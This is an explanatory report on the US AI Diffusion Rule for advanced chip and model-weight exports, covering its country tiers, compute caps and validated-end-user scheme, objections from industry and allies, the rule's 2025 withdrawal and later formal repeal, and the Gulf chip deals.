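# Peter Harrell on the AI Diffusion Rule and Its Withdrawal in 2025

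## Who is Peter Harrell, and what did the AI diffusion rule do?

The AI diffusion rule was a US regulation that set terms for exporting advanced AI chips to every country. The Biden administration issued it as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It sorted countries into three groups, capped the computing power that most of them could import, and for the first time put export controls on trained AI models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule. Peter Harrell, an American lawyer who worked on sanctions under Presidents Obama and Biden, comments publicly on export controls and other economic tools of US foreign policy.

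Harrell joined the State Department in 2009 and was its deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions from 2012 to 2014. He then practised law and held a fellowship at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. From January 2021 through 2022 he was the White House's senior director for international economics, a joint post on the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment's staff biography, *Peter Harrell*, he worked there on supply chains, telecommunications, a data-privacy agreement with the European Union, the screening of foreign investment, and sanctions and export controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The United States issued its first controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, while he was still in the post, but the biography does not mention them.

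He had therefore been out of the White House for two years when the diffusion rule appeared. He is now a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and a visiting scholar at Georgetown University's Institute of International Economic Law. He also hosts a podcast, *Security Economics*, and works as an attorney advising companies and investors on sanctions, trade compliance and geopolitical risk, according to *Peter Harrell*, a speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Such clients would want advice on export rules, but neither biography names any, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them had a stake in chip exports.

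### Why the administration wanted a worldwide rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology, wrote the rule. Its October 2022 controls required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. BIS judged that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small numbers of these chips for weapons design and surveillance. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to companies anywhere with a parent in China or another state under an arms embargo.

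Chips and computing still seemed to be reaching China. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, describes further worries in Washington that Chinese institutions were building data centres abroad behind shell companies and renting computing from foreign cloud services. Controls on shipments to China do not cover rented chips, because those chips never enter the country. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also mentions smuggling. BIS did not estimate how many chips were diverted by any of these routes,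 so it is hard to judge the size of the problem from the preamble alone.

The other pressure came from the Gulf, where governments wanted very large numbers of US chips and also had close ties with China. Under the 2023 controls, each big sale needed its own licence. Winter-Levy, a colleague of Harrell's at Carnegie who writes only for himself, describes the case of G42, an Emirati technology company. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner, and in return got access to Nvidia chips. Microsoft and the administration both considered the deal a success, but it was slow, and officials did not think they could repeat it country by country. They wanted standard terms that a buyer could read in advance.

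The caps on whole countries, a seemingly blunt response to smuggling, were a concession to the limits of enforcement, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In its account, BIS could not watch every data centre, so it would reduce the number of surplus chips that might end up in China.

In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the lawyer Aaron Cooper (2025) writes that besides preventing diversion, the rule was meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. This second purpose more easily explains the rule's limits on trusted American companies building abroad. BIS also gave a security reason for these limits, arguing that every export of this technology carries some risk of theft, even one to a close ally.

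### Three tiers and a cap

To make an AI model, a developer runs data through thousands of chips for months. This produces the model weights, a set of numbers without which the model's code gives meaningless output. BIS put controls on both the chips and the weights, reasoning that someone with neither cannot make or run a frontier model.

By default, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, including allies. This applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance density. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS made exceptions to the requirement, and how generous they were depended mostly on where the buyer and its parent company were headquartered. The regulation used lists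 of countries, which lawyers and commentators called tiers.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms would, in its view, use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies from these places could buy unlimited chips for use there without a licence, once they had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. A Chinese company's Berlin subsidiary did not qualify, because eligibility depended on where the ultimate parent company was based.

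Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed states, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Covington listed 23 such states. For Tier 3, BIS kept its existing presumption that it would deny any licence.

All other countries fell into Tier 2, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country for 2025 to 2027 reached 790,000,000 TPP, and would deny applications after that. The cap applied to installed chips, so a chip that failed or left the country freed up room, and chips from before 2025 did not count. BIS could as much as double the cap for a country whose government gave the United States satisfactory security assurances. Applicants had to attach a real purchase order, and licences generally lasted a year. Both conditions would have made it harder for a middleman to hoard a country's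 quota.

Two kinds of shipment were exempt from the cap. Private companies could receive chips for building or storing hardware, so long as the finished goods were not bound for Tier 3. Any buyer outside Tier 3 could also receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, provided its parent was not from Tier 3 either. The White House described this second exception, somewhat loosely, as one for small "chip orders". AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial online copy of the operative text, gives the limit as a yearly total for each ultimate owner across all sellers, so a buyer could not have avoided it by splitting a large purchase among subsidiaries or suppliers. The exception also did not cover sales through distributors.

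### Validated end users

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user. BIS would vet the company once, and it could then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule offered two versions of this status.

The universal version was for companies from Tier 1, in practice the large cloud providers. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, within limits on where their computing could sit:

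- no more than 25 per cent of the company's total AI computing power outside Tier 1;
- no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1;
- for companies with headquarters in the United States, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

These were shares of everything the company and its affiliates owned, so a provider could expand abroad as fast as it liked if it also expanded at home.

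The national version was also open to companies from Tier 2, and required a separate approval for each country. It gave companies a set allowance that rose each quarter, from 633,000,000 TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027. BIS set these figures by estimating how large a cluster the most advanced models would need, and then keeping the allowance "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". The allowance did not count against the country's cap. BIS said openly that a tight cap for ordinary buyers would push serious ones to accept its security terms.

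A validated company had to meet the US government's "High" security standard for cloud services, with a yearly outside audit, and vet anyone with unescorted access to the data centre. It also had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Tier 3 companies from its supply chain, and report its chip holdings to BIS twice a year. National applicants also had to show that they could verify their chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

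The rule is inconsistent about whether Tier 2 companies needed an arrangement between their government and Washington to get national status, which mattered a good deal to them. The guidelines attached to the rule require one, but the section on applications provides only that Washington *may* seek one. Covington took the softer reading, that some applicants would have to wait for an arrangement.

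### The control on model weights

Weights are harder to guard than chips, because anyone who steals them once can copy them without limit. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. The requirement also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. Tier 1 companies could still keep such weights in Tier 2 data centres that met the security standards. The rule put no new restriction on using the models over the internet, so customers almost anywhere could continue to do so.

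BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability and acknowledged that better measures might emerge. According to Winter-Levy, no existing model exceeded the threshold when the rule came out. BIS did not control open-weight models, judging that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. The capability threshold for controlling closed models would therefore rise as open models improved.

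All of this took effect on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule, so it became law before BIS had considered public comments. Companies had until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards and until 15 May 2025, also the deadline for comments, to comply with the rest. Just before the May deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

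### The numbers for one country

TPP figures are easier to understand as numbers of chips. The White House equated the small-order limit of 26,900,000 TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, or roughly 15,800 TPP a chip. That matches Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI data centres when BIS was drafting the rule. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). At 15,800 TPP a chip, the country cap equals 50,000 chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also puts the cap at 50,000 H100 equivalents.

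| Limit | TPP | H100 chips (approx.) | Counts toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | No |
| Tier 2 country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | – |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | – |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | No |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | No |

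For example, a university in Poland, a Tier 2 country, that bought 1,500 H100s in 2025 would have used 23.7 million TPP. It would have needed only a signed statement that it was under the yearly limit, not a licence, and the purchase would not have counted against Poland's cap. If it had bought another 500 chips that year, it would have exceeded the limit and had to apply for a licence.

If a Polish cloud company with no special status had ordered 20,000 H100s, or 316 million TPP, BIS would presumably have approved the licence, and the order would have used 40 per cent of the national cap. A second order of that size would have brought the total to 80 per cent, and a third would have exceeded the cap. BIS would then have refused at least the excess, unless Poland had reached an agreement with the United States.

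With national validated status, the same company could have held about 60,000 H100s by the middle of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, more than six times what all of Poland's ordinary buyers could have shared. An American cloud provider with universal status and the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in Poland and up to 250,000 in all countries outside Tier 1, as long as it kept half a million in the United States. The cap would have restricted buyers most if they were too big for the small-order exception and unable or unwilling to go through vetting.

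In a single cluster running at around 40 per cent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap by itself therefore left a training run of that size within a Tier 2 country's physical reach in 2025. But it limited the country's ability to keep up with the leading developers, which BIS expected to be building clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

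## What has Harrell said about the rule, and how does it compare with the objections of industry and allies?

Harrell made no known public comment on the diffusion rule from January to early May 2025, though he may have made one elsewhere, for instance on X or LinkedIn. His podcast, Security Economics (2025), mostly covered tariffs in those months, but two episodes dealt with related subjects. On 15 February he discussed trade and AI with C.J. Mahoney, a trade official in Trump's first term who had since become a deputy general counsel at Microsoft and was speaking for himself. On 8 March he interviewed the economist Jason Furman on topics including AI regulation and export controls. Neither episode description mentions the diffusion rule, so it is unclear whether they discussed it.

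Harrell was present when the rule came up in a podcast discussion in August 2025, three months after the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal. Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare and the University of Texas, were discussing a deal that let Nvidia sell chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The host, Alan Rozenshtein, mentioned the rule while asking Winter-Levy about the history of chip controls. Winter-Levy answered, and Harrell added nothing. Harrell was there mainly to discuss the deal's legality, and at the end he said he would defer to Winter-Levy and to Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, "on all things ai". That may be why he has so little on record about the rule.

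Harrell's views on the tiers and the caps are unknown, and they cannot be inferred from his affiliations. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an article by Winter-Levy and another colleague that favoured keeping some form of country tiers. In the same month ITIF (2025), the think tank that hosts Harrell's speaker page, complained that US chip controls had expanded "to an almost comical extent". His service under two Democratic presidents is also a poor guide, because the argument did not follow party lines. According to Semafor, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, jointly warned the Biden administration against "draconian restrictions". Administration officials pointed to Republicans who wanted tighter controls. The objections that follow are therefore other people's, not Harrell's.

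### Lost sales and Chinese suppliers

Nvidia, which makes most of the affected chips, attacked the rule on the day it appeared. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called it "unprecedented and misguided", as Swanson (2025) reported in *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread*. In a statement, Nvidia accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes" and complained that the rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the rule would not affect gaming chips, according to Good Morning America.

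The economic argument is that American companies would lose sales under the rule as buyers turned to other suppliers, probably in China. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that limits on about 150 "middle-tier" countries would reduce demand for US-designed chips and give those countries a reason to build computing systems without them. The damage could last, because a buyer that has rewritten its software for another company's chips has less reason to come back. In Fox News' *Biden looks to limit AI product exports*, Stephen Ezell of ITIF predicted that if Washington forced countries to choose between the United States and China, "many will pick China". Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the software company Oracle's claim that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 per cent.

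Oracle's figure is hard to believe. Buyers in the United States faced no cap, and neither did companies from the 18 partner countries buying chips for use in those countries. Most of the world's AI computing was in the United States. Even if every Tier 2 country had stopped buying American chips, the market would have shrunk by far less than four fifths.

Limited supply is another, more general reason to doubt that Nvidia would have lost much in the short run. Winter-Levy said on *Scaling Laws* that through 2024 and the first half of 2025 Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. If BIS had refused a licence for 10,000 chips to a buyer in Brazil, someone in Texas or Japan would probably have bought them. The cap would then have changed who received the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. According to The National (2025), Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also denied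 at a symposium in April that the controls had hurt companies such as Nvidia.

But the country caps ran to the end of 2027, so they could easily have outlasted the shortage. Winter-Levy said Nvidia still wanted the Chinese market because it would need as many customers as possible once demand elsewhere eased, and the same reasoning applies to Tier 2 countries. The predicted loss of sales is therefore more plausible for 2027 than for 2025.

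For buyers to switch to China, Chinese companies would also need chips to sell them. Winter-Levy cited a Trump administration estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, could make about 200,000 AI chips a year. Nvidia was making millions. Even if each Huawei chip matched an H100 and Huawei exported all of them, a year's output would have equalled the caps of just four Tier 2 countries. In practice, Chinese companies wanted those chips themselves. The IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, a submission from a think tank that studies AI policy, points out that leaders at DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged that US controls affected their access to computing.

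Huawei's supply was also less secure than it appears from the number. A commentary in The Wire China describes reports from October 2024 that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had produced at least hundreds of thousands of controlled AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei. BIS moved to close that route in January 2025 with a separate rule on chip factories. Egan said on *Scaling Laws* that US controls kept China from importing the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and that China could not yet make equivalent memory itself. A Tier 2 buyer who could not get American chips in early 2025 would have struggled to find Chinese replacements in any quantity.

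David Sacks, the Trump White House's AI adviser, drew a different conclusion from China's progress. He argued that overly strict controls had helped Huawei and that China was within two years of the United States in chip design, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Both descriptions could be right, since a company can design a good chip and still be unable to make many of them. The objection depends on how quickly production would grow and whether the diffusion rule would have made it grow faster. Supporters of controls reply that China was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its chip industry and would not spend less if it could buy a few more Nvidia chips. This is a good answer about sales to China but a weaker one about Tier 2, where the rule might have given Huawei foreign customers it would not otherwise have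 had. Egan, who supports strict controls, also thought that China might in time subsidise inferior chips to draw other countries into its ecosystem, as it had used state support to dominate critical minerals.

Harrell has described one version of this argument. He suggested on *Scaling Laws* that Trump had allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, because he accepted that the chips were old and that it was better to keep China "hooked" on American technology than to have it develop its own. Harrell did not say whether he found this reasoning convincing. He did say that if the H20 posed a security threat, the government could tailor a control to it, for example by requiring a weaker chip or checking who would use it. The diffusion rule also relied on checking users, through its validated end user programme, but Harrell did not make that connection.

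The technology industry was also divided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could "comply fully with this rule's high security standards" and still serve its customers abroad. Microsoft was well placed to do both because, as a large American cloud provider, it could expect universal validated status. It might also have gained customers in countries where local companies had trouble buying chips. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, also thought firms could still compete abroad under the rule. He told Swanson it would keep American and allied supply chains from moving to "the highest subsidy bidder".

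### A rule made in a hurry

Much of the early criticism was about procedure. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that the administration was making such a large change days before leaving office and without "any meaningful input from industry". Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, supported the rule's security aims but was "deeply concerned" that BIS had gone outside standard rulemaking procedures. These complaints all appear in Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*.

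Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said agencies had met many times over eight months and had taken account of what the private sector told them. Officials also had some contact with foreign governments. In the talk *AI National Security Policy*, McNaughton, a former BIS official who worked on the team that wrote the rule, recalls spending about three weeks in the Middle East discussing AI exports with governments there.

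These accounts can be reconciled. Officials can spend months asking companies about their data centres without showing them a draft, and those companies may feel, with some justification, that they weren't consulted on the rule itself. US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposed regulation and take comments before it becomes binding, so BIS could do this. Nvidia's complaint that the rule lacked "proper legislative review" is weaker, because Congress had delegated these decisions to the Commerce Department. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security also told Semafor that the framework was still subject to congressional review.

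Officials did not publish a draft because they expected buyers to stockpile chips while BIS considered the comments. One official cited Huawei, which bought enough chips for years of telecom equipment before earlier controls on it took effect. The same official estimated that American AI models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, so "every minute counts".

The stockpiling argument is only partly convincing, because the rule gave most exporters until 15 May to comply. Buyers in countries that had not previously needed a licence still had four months to stock up, though a proposal followed by a final rule would have given them longer, perhaps a year. Raimondo presented the long comment period as an advantage and said she expected the next administration to make changes in response. The comment period gave companies a real chance to be heard, but only after the main decisions had been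 made, and they had to prepare to comply with terms that the government expected to revise.

Some companies thought that further delay would be worse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its submission to the government that postponing the framework would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. It added that controls would be most effect​ive if the government applied them immediately, while Chinese chips still had production problems and used much more power than American ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in limiting their computing power. Concern about third countries has continued since the rule was withdrawn. BIS cited the risk of diversion when it introduced new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim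 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Allies in the second tier

The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in Tier 2, along with friendly countries such as Israel, Switzerland and Mexico. Boak and O'Brien (2025), in *Biden's administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips*, report that EU officials raised concerns about the restrictions as soon as the administration announced them.

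The rule did not fit well with the EU's single market, in which companies can normally sell and invest across borders on equal terms. A German company could buy any number of chips for a data centre in Germany, but a Polish company building next door would have needed individual licences or American vetting to exceed the small-order limit. Poland and Portugal are also in NATO, so their governments could reasonably ask why Washington trusted them with its defence plans but not with unlimited chips.

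BIS answered that it had chosen the 18 partners partly for their measures against diversion, and an ally can have weak export enforcement. It could also point out that Tier 2 status did not cut a country off. American cloud providers could build in Poland, and the Polish government could double its cap by giving security assurances. Sullivan said the rule would encourage partners to use "trusted vendors" that met American standards. This might have been enough for a Polish hospital or bank that only wanted to rent computing, but it offered little to a Polish company that wanted to own the data centre, or to a government that wanted one under national control.

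The rule was also a harsher change for some American allies than for the Gulf states that had prompted much of it. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that companies already needed a licence for each shipment to the United Arab Emirates. An Emirati buyer that passed the vetting could therefore have found the new system easier than the old one. Portugal and Switzerland, which had not needed licences for these chips, now faced a cap.

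Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought this might do more harm than the lost business. He told GZERO Media that the rule might make smuggling to China more difficult but could also damage relations with the allies it did not favor. Harithas (2025), in the CSIS analysis of the rule, expected the damage to be gradual. Western governments have recently talked of "de-risking", or reducing their dependence on China, and Harithas argued that Tier 2 countries might start to think of the United States in the same way. Over time they would make choices that reduced Washington's control, without openly defying it.

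One such choice might be to move to open models, since a Tier 2 developer could escape the control on model weights by publishing them. Harithas worried that this would push Tier 2 countries towards open-source AI just as China, through DeepSeek and others, was presenting itself as its backer. The incentive was probably small while no model had reached the training threshold, but it would have grown as developers trained larger models.

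Harrell has made no known comment on how the rule treated allies. Egan warned on *Scaling Laws* that U.S. dealings with China over the H20 would make allied governments doubt U.S. consistency.

### A cap that did not grow

Another weakness of the country cap was that BIS set it in total processing performance (TPP), which rises with each new generation of chips. Nvidia's next main data-centre chip after the H100, the B200, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 (2,250 × 16). A cap worth 50,000 H100s therefore allows only about 22,000 B200s.

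This is a weak objection on its own. Those 22,000 newer chips can do roughly as much arithmetic as the 50,000 older ones, with fewer servers, so a country would not have lost computing power by buying them. But everyone else's computing would have kept growing, and a country with a fixed allowance would have fallen further behind each year. A model that needed 10,000 chips to train in 2025 might be unremarkable two years later.

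BIS expected the largest clusters to grow quickly. It tied the allowance for a national validated end user to that growth, and the allowance rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country cap stayed the same.

| | Early 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for one national validated company (TPP) | 633,000,000 | 5,064,000,000 |
| Cap for all of a country's ordinary buyers (TPP) | 790,000,000 | 790,000,000 |
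| Country cap as a share of one company's allowance | 125% | 16% |

At the start, all the ordinary buyers in a Tier 2 country together could have owned somewhat more computing than one vetted company. By 2027 they would have been limited to about a sixth as much as one such company. BIS wanted serious buyers to go through vetting, so it may have regarded this as a strength. The administration also stressed that the small-order exception covered the "overwhelming majority" of orders. But BIS set that limit in TPP as well, and it would have covered only about 750 B200s. More orders would have exceeded it as buyers moved to newer chips.

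Sullivan acknowledged that officials would have to adjust the controls "as new realities come forward", and BIS could have raised the cap at any time. But a company planning a data centre could not count on that. It would have needed to know in 2025 whether it could still expand in 2027, and the rule scheduled increases only for companies that had accepted vetting.

How much this mattered depends on what Tier 2 countries wanted the chips for. If they wanted to train models that rivalled the best American ones, the rule was meant to stop them. But a source at Nvidia told The National that the rule would make it harder for countries such as the United Arab Emirates to build capacity for uses well short of the frontier. Egan said on *Scaling Laws* that people in other capitals tend to ask about medicine and drug discovery more than about the most advanced models. Running existing models for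 millions of patients or students also takes many chips, and the cap counted those chips the same way as chips used to train frontier models.

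## What did the May 2025 withdrawal change?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would repeal it. Companies could then ignore the rule without much fear of punishment, but it remained law for another 18 months, and this mismatch caused most of the later confusion.

BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Industry and allied governments had been making similar points since January, and BIS added no new evidence. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. He said the administration would share American AI with "trusted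 foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. Biden officials had described their own policy in much the same way, so companies learned little about what would come next. BIS promised one regulation to formalise the repeal and another to replace the rule, but set no date for either.

BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, which made some business riskier. In the first, it warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including certain models of Huawei's Ascend. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the warning concerned General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from dealing in an item when they know that someone has broken export law in connection with it. The second document covered the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that if such models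 could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, BIS might put the foreign company that trained them on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if nobody had broken an export rule. The third listed warning signs of diversion and the checks that sellers should make.

None of these documents was a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) warned that the guidance might itself trigger licence requirements. A cloud company in Malaysia that rented chips to a Chinese AI developer therefore had more reason to worry after the announcement. BIS was still trying to stop China from getting computing power through third countries, but it now relied more on companies to vet their customers and less on limiting how many chips a country could buy.

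Harrell is not known to have commented publicly on the withdrawal, or on the chip deals that President Trump announced in the Gulf that week, though he may have discussed them on his podcast or on social media. Two of his Carnegie colleagues, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), proposed in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* that the deals be judged by whether Trump had used American leverage over AI to reduce the risks. It is unclear whether Harrell agrees.

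### Announcing a repeal and completing one

To remove a regulation, an agency has to publish a new one in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The new regulation then changes the text of the Code of Federal Regulations. The diffusion rule had already changed that text when it took effect in January 2025, though compliance was not yet required. The May announcement was a press release, so it left all of the rule's wording in place.

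On its website, BIS wrote that it had "announced" a rescission of the rule, but in the PDF version of the same press release it wrote that it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was more accurate, since the law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that BIS had still not formally repealed the rule.

By then Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the Comptroller General before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule under special procedures. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

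GAO found that Congress could not yet review the planned repeal of the diffusion rule, because the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But the order not to enforce the rule was already final and applied to every company the rule covered. GAO concluded that this order was itself a rule and that BIS had to submit it to Congress, which BIS had not done.

Commerce had argued that the press release was only the first step in a longer process, citing the test courts use to decide whether an agency's action is final. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule. Commerce also argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion, as the Justice Department had in 2018 when it adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings. GAO had found that the 2018 policy did not need to go to Congress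 because it left the underlying immigration law unchanged. It had reached a similar view of a 12-month period of leniency for student borrowers, during which payments still fell due and interest built up. BIS, by contrast, had set no end date and was acting as if the diffusion rule no longer existed.

This reasoning has a weak point, because GAO accepted that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect but found that the press release had changed companies' rights and obligations. Commerce could answer that the obligations remained and only the chance of punishment had changed, as with the border policy. In practice, though, GAO's argument is stronger. Few companies would apply for a licence after the agency that issues it had told them they didn't need to, and Commerce had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

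Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. The decision had little direct effect because GAO cannot make an agency comply. Congress could in theory have voted to reject the order not to enforce the rule, but the resolution would have needed either Trump's signature, against his own administration's policy, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

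### Companies that had relied on the announcement

The decision mattered more to exporters' lawyers. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still in force and that no legally valid action had excused companies from complying. It advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule, a year after BIS had told them it would not enforce it.

Suppose an American distributor sent 5,000 H100s to a Polish cloud company in July 2025 without a licence. That is about three times the yearly limit for small orders, so under the diffusion rule the distributor needed a licence unless the buyer had validated status. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so it could still act in July 2030, under a different president. Under General Prohibition 10, a firm that serviced or resold those chips, knowing that the distributor had shipped them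 unlawfully, might also be breaking the law.

The risk was probably small. The distributor could say it had done what BIS publicly said it could do, and a court would probably take that seriously. Pillsbury also thought companies could arguably show they had relied on the press release. But a bank or an insurer might still have asked about past shipments, and before the formal repeal a lawyer could not truthfully have told them the rule was gone.

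BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a new regulation on remote access to chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the agency never enforced the rule. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips and, according to Morrison Foerster, the control on model weights. But BIS kept the licence exception for companies that receive chips to manufacture hardware, and the worldwide scope of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

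The repeal took effect on the day it was published and did not apply retroactively from May 2025, so the distributor in the example would presumably still have to rely on the press release if anyone challenged its 2025 shipment.

### The Gulf deals

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the week of the announcement, and the largest chip deals were with the Saudis and the Emiratis. Nvidia said it would send 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a new Saudi AI company, for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). This was probably a first shipment, since 18,000 chips would use less than a tenth of that power. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund agreed to acquire "several hundred thousand" chips from Nvidia and AMD.

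The Emirati plan was larger. In *Has Trump sold out US tech's future?*, Mickle and Swanson (2025) reported an agreement to deliver hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year for one of the world's biggest data-centre hubs. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, puts the figure in the preliminary agreement at 500,000 a year, starting in 2025. G42 and American cloud companies were to run the site.

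These numbers can be compared with the diffusion rule's limits by treating each chip as a B200, with a TPP of 36,000.

| Deal | Chips | TPP (approx.) | Share of the 2025–2027 country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, announced shipment | 18,000 | 648,000,000 | 82% |
| United Arab Emirates, one year | 500,000 | 18,000,000,000 | 2,280% |

The first Saudi shipment would have fit under the cap, though it would have left little for anyone else in the country. One year of the Emirati plan would have been about 23 times the three-year cap and more than three times the 2027 allowance for a single nationally validated company. The diffusion rule might not have blocked all of it, because American cloud providers with universal status could have installed some chips there outside the cap. How much it would have blocked depends on how ownership of the chips was to be split between G42 and the American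 companies.

After the withdrawal, the Gulf states still needed licences for chips, as they had since 2023, and a Commerce official told Axios that the department would still have to approve any deal. BIS could now approve much larger numbers of chips without going against its published policy, but buyers no longer had published terms to meet. The Trump administration went back to negotiating with each government, as Biden officials had done over G42.

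The public therefore knew little about the conditions. Axios quotes a promise that the Emirati project would meet "robust US security standards", which could mean the rule's detailed requirements or something much looser. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not yet disclosed crucial terms and might not have settled them. Progress was also slower than the announcements implied. AGSI later described Gulf governments as still waiting for formal export licences, so the announced numbers are a poor guide to how many chips arrived.

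### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

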